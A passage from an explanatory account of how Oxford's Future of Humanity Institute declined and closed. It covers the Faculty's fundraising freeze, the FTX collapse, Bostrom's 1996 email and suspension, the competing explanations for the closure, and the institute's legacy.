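Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson, a philosopher of physics, became the Faculty's chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment, so only the former staff's side is known. His exact title is uncertain, because the University of Oxford submission lists Ursula Coope as Chair of the Faculty. It also mentions a Chair of the Faculty Board, which may have been Timpson's post.

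Bostrom did not want to discuss individuals. He told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when it was facing new rules and procedures that he thought were meant to "throw sand into the gears". If he remembers the dates correctly, the restrictions were increasing before the freeze began.

FHI also tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to argue to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that FHI should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. He does not date the approach or report the vice-chancellor's answer. His article discloses that Open Philanthropy also funds Asterisk, the magazine that published it. The request was awkward whatever its merits, because the donor of the largest gift in the Faculty's history was asking the university to loosen the Faculty's control over the institute that had received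 the gift.

### How the institute shrank

FHI's short contracts made the freeze especially damaging. If everyone is on a contract of two or three years, between a third and a half of the contracts end each year, and an institute that cannot replace the staff who leave shrinks quickly. Sandberg writes that FHI lost lead researchers, and especially junior researchers, because of the freeze.

GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, left in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Sandberg, it left to escape the Faculty administration's restrictions.

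In the same year FHI moved from Littlegate House to Trajan House, a former school building on Mill Street. It shared the building with the Global Priorities Institute, the Centre for Effective Altruism and other non-profits. As university employees, FHI's staff were not allowed to use the building's nap room. Ough thinks moving in with effective altruist organisations may not have helped FHI's relations with the university. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told him the university had a grudge against effective altruism.

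The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same Faculty, worked in the same building and had close ties to effective altruism, yet it outlived FHI. This makes it less likely that the Faculty held a general grudge. Ough describes the institute as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to understand. By the Faculty's count, it had produced 15 high-quality publications in top journals within about three years of opening, the kind of success that Bowerman said the Faculty recognised.

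Singh left in June 2022, after periods of working up to 22 hours a day. By then, FHI's headcount had fallen to what it was when she arrived in 2017. Ough gives no number, but FHI had reported around 24 people in 2016, including research associates, so it had probably lost at least a third of its staff since the peak. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours. Sandberg notes that FHI also lost the ability to update its website during 2022.

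## Suspension, closure and the explanations given, 2023 to 2026

The freeze still prevented most hiring in the summer of 2022, but FHI's prospects seemed to be improving because a donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken an interest in its subject. He was an effective altruist who had made billions from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded.

### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to pay for research on humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead had left Open Philanthropy to run it, which gave FHI a well-informed potential funder. Ough writes that every other person at Trajan House, including FHI's staff, seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning large gifts to causes associated with longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher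 at FHI, remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Toby Ord was apparently one of the few who held back.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, not in October as Ough says. The fund's team resigned the same day and warned that it would probably be unable to honour its grants, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters report. Fortune (2022) reported that MacAskill, one of those who resigned, said Bankman-Fried had deceived him. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

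Neither Ough nor Sandberg mentions any grant from Bankman-Fried to FHI, and the fundraising freeze would have made one hard to accept. So FHI probably lost a potential donor rather than income. The fraud also hurt FHI's reputation, since in Ough's account it discredited everyone connected with effective altruism. By this time FHI's seminars were tailing off. Hammond told Ough that it felt as if the institute "was dying a slow death".

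### The 1996 email

Bostrom was 23 and a student in London when he sent the email to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, during a discussion about offensive ways of putting things. He wrote that he had always liked a bluntly objective style, and as an example he asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people. He said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, but that he did not dislike black people or think it right to treat them badly. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* reported that he had begun to think he would have little success with most people if he talked like that, because they would hear only hatred. He used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear.

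Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who now attacks the movement, found the email in the list's archives. Bostrom heard that somebody was searching them and published the email himself, hoping to "get ahead" of them, according to The Daily Beast. He dated his apology 9 January 2023. Sandberg posted it on Twitter because Bostrom does not use the site.

In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and the slur repulsive, and said he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now". The "then" is hard to accept, because in 1996 he had said he thought the sentence was true and, in a passage Ough quotes, had cited his reading in support of it.

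The apology also drew criticism. Bostrom blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability, and called this a moral travesty. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and left the debate to others. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening and some forms of enhancement. Torres and other critics took the two documents as evidence that eugenics was behind longtermism. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former colleague told Ough it was "insensitive".

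### Suspension and finding

The student newspaper The Oxford Blue reported that the university had opened an investigation. The university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. According to Ough, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do anything connected with FHI, and a former staff member described him as "an extreme stickler for rules". FHI's remaining staff wanted to know where the institute stood, but Ough heard that the university refused to speak to them, saying this was a matter for the director.

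In its finding of 10 August 2023, seven months after the apology, the university told Bostrom that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed his apology was sincere. It was also encouraged by what it called his journey of reflection. Bostrom has added an extract from the finding to the apology on his website. He chose the extract, and it omits some text, but its main conclusion is clear. He returned to work as director.

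### The rescue plans and the closure

FHI's senior staff had been looking for a way to save the institute throughout this period. Ough lists four ideas:

- Bostrom would stay on as director of research and hand the management to a chief executive;
- FHI would join one of Oxford's colleges, which are separate from its faculties;
- it would transfer to the Faculty of Physics;
- it would leave the university altogether.

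The first plan would have dealt most directly with Cotton-Barratt's and Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaints about Bostrom's management. Ough does not explain why it failed. GovAI had already shown that a team could leave Oxford and do well, but staff were reluctant to give up their connection with the university.

The Physics plan got as far as discussions with that faculty. FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged it, but Ough gives no evidence for this. Physics would also have had its own reasons to hesitate over a group with a frozen budget and a suspended or recently suspended director.

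In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Because the institute had always employed people on short-term contracts, the Faculty could close it without dismissing anyone. The news seems to have been poorly communicated. In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted Hammond at his desk, told him that FHI was closing and asked for his computer back. Hammond told Ough that he was not surprised to hear it from the IT worker.

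FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom was working on a book in an Alpine chalet and told Ough that the end came as a relief. He had expected the Faculty to let the institute "bleed out". In Oxford, Ord organised a pub evening that the staff called FHI's wake. In his eulogy, Ord said that the institute's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Afterwards he put the closing statement on the website.

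### What the two sides said in public

The university told Cherwell that it had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI, and thanked the researchers for their important contribution. In the version it sent to Ough, it wrote, "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research", and added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. It did not mention the freeze, the contracts or Bostrom's suspension.

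In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty and then listed the freeze, the decision on contracts and the closure. It left out the email, the investigation and Bankman-Fried, and admitted no fault of its own. Sandberg is more candid about FHI's failings in his final report, but he too omits the email and the suspension from his account of the last years. The institute's website now links to the chapter in Ough's 2025 book, but the statement still has the same gaps.

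The two sides also differ slightly on who was responsible. The university presented the closure as its own decision, while FHI attributed the loss of its contracts to the Faculty. Both accounts may be right, since the Faculty could have decided to stop staffing the institute before the university formally closed it.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. The reason is believable, because Sandberg himself accepts that the Faculty had limited capacity to hire even before the freeze.

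This explanation is less convincing for late 2023. FHI had been shrinking for three years, so there was much less to manage. Open Philanthropy had also given money for FHI's administration, although that money may never have paid for anyone in the Faculty's office. The freeze on fundraising blocked new grants that could have helped to pay for administrators.

Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced the Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, promising a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. In his book, Ough assumes that the university designed the lab to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and much more deference to classical philosophy, but he has no document to prove this. The announcement suggests that the Faculty lacked capacity for FHI in particular rather than for this kind of research in general, although a new lab might need far less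 administration than FHI did because it can start small and follow the Faculty's procedures from its first day.

The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before Bostrom published it. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the incident had contributed to the closure and was told it had not. The university had a motive to say so, since it had just cleared him and could not easily punish his institute for the same offence. Even if the answer was honest, the email probably harmed FHI indirectly. The suspension kept its director from speaking to his colleagues when the institute most needed someone to negotiate for it, and the controversy made FHI less attractive to any college or faculty that might have taken it in. Within about four months of the finding, the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts.

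Bankman-Fried's fraud also came too late to cause the freeze. Oxford was still accepting effective altruist money after FTX collapsed, which weakens the wider theory that it disliked effective altruism. At some point after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 towards the running costs of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and it routed part of the money through the university.

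In his 2025 book, Ough presented the Global Priorities Institute as the organisation that had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy. The institute closed at the end of July that year. Its website describes seven years of papers, workshops and fellowships but gives no reason for the closure. The comparison with FHI is now weaker, because the two institutes closed within 16 months of each other. Still, the Faculty did not treat them alike, since the Global Priorities Institute was receiving large grants while FHI could barely raise money. Effective altruism alone probably does not explain FHI's closure.

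FHI's own conduct better explains how the trouble started. The institute had skipped procedures and neglected relationships for years before the freeze. But this does not explain why nobody repaired its relationship with the Faculty. By 2023 FHI was small, and its senior staff were willing to discuss taking the management away from Bostrom. The Faculty may no longer have trusted the institute to change, and Bostrom's apology, which his own colleagues thought showed poor judgement, would not have helped.

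The remaining explanation, and the one most former staff give, is hostility. Bostrom called the situation with the Faculty "intolerable", though he was gentle about the individuals in it. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI, and a former member of the institute wondered whether its success had made people jealous. The fundraising freeze and the refusal to talk to staff during the suspension look unfriendly. After the closure, university staff even forbade the other organisations in Trajan House to use FHI's empty room. But these accounts all come from one side, and exhausted administrators dealing with a troublesome institute might have behaved in much the same way without wanting to destroy it.

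Lack of capacity, FHI's conduct and the Faculty's ill feeling were probably all present in 2020, and each would have made the others worse. The freeze itself then caused much of the damage. Three years later, FHI had lost most of the people and projects that would have made it hard to close, and the Faculty could close it just by letting the last contracts run out.

### Arguments about the legacy

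The Guardian reported the closure under the headline "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher" and, according to Ough, retold the scandals of effective altruism. Ough replied in his book that the newspaper was making the most of a single donation. The headline does give readers a poor idea of who paid for the institute, but the scandals were real, and FHI's closing statement did not mention them.

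Torres made a more serious charge, calling FHI's work a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids", as Cherwell reported. FHI spent its early years on human enhancement, and Bostrom still defends some of it. He points out that bioethicists sometimes use "eugenics" broadly enough to cover the genetic screening that IVF clinics already offer. The word fits some of what he supports under that definition. But most readers will think of coercion and racial hierarchy, and Bostrom says he rejects both. The university's finding concerned Bostrom's views, not the institute's research, so it does not settle this argument.

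Carla Cremer, the former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of FHI's work was poor and "maybe even harmful" to the understanding of global risk. She thought it a mistake to sort existential risks into separate categories, such as AI and biological threats, when the same institutions and incentives may raise the danger from all of them. In Ough's example, FHI's kind of researcher would develop better protective equipment against a pandemic, while someone taking Cremer's approach would start with the factory farms that make outbreaks more likely. FHI usually answered that a small institute could not expect quick results from tackling causes on that scale.

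Seth Baum, of the think tank GCRI, thought that some of Bostrom's forecasts about AI had become outdated but said that FHI had backed up its fame with "significant research". Ough believes that AI governance would have emerged without FHI, but later and with fewer skilled people. He also suggests that *Superintelligence* may have done harm by showing people such as Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, how powerful advanced AI could be. Bostrom told him that it was too early to tell whether the institute had been a success.

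### Where the people and the money went

Most of the senior researchers stayed in the same field. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI, and Eric Drexler continued to work on AI governance. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new institute in Stockholm, where he has a similarly broad brief. According to Ough's book, Ord is at Forethought, an Oxford non-profit with no ties to the university, alongside MacAskill and the former FHI researcher Fin Moorhouse, but according to Ough's magazine article, he works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Bostrom left university life, telling Ough in 2024, "I feel I've had my fill of academia."

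It is less clear what happened to the unspent part of the 2018 grant. Sandberg does not say where it ended up, and Open Philanthropy's list of grants records no refund. The money may have gone back to the donor, stayed with the university or never left the donor's account.
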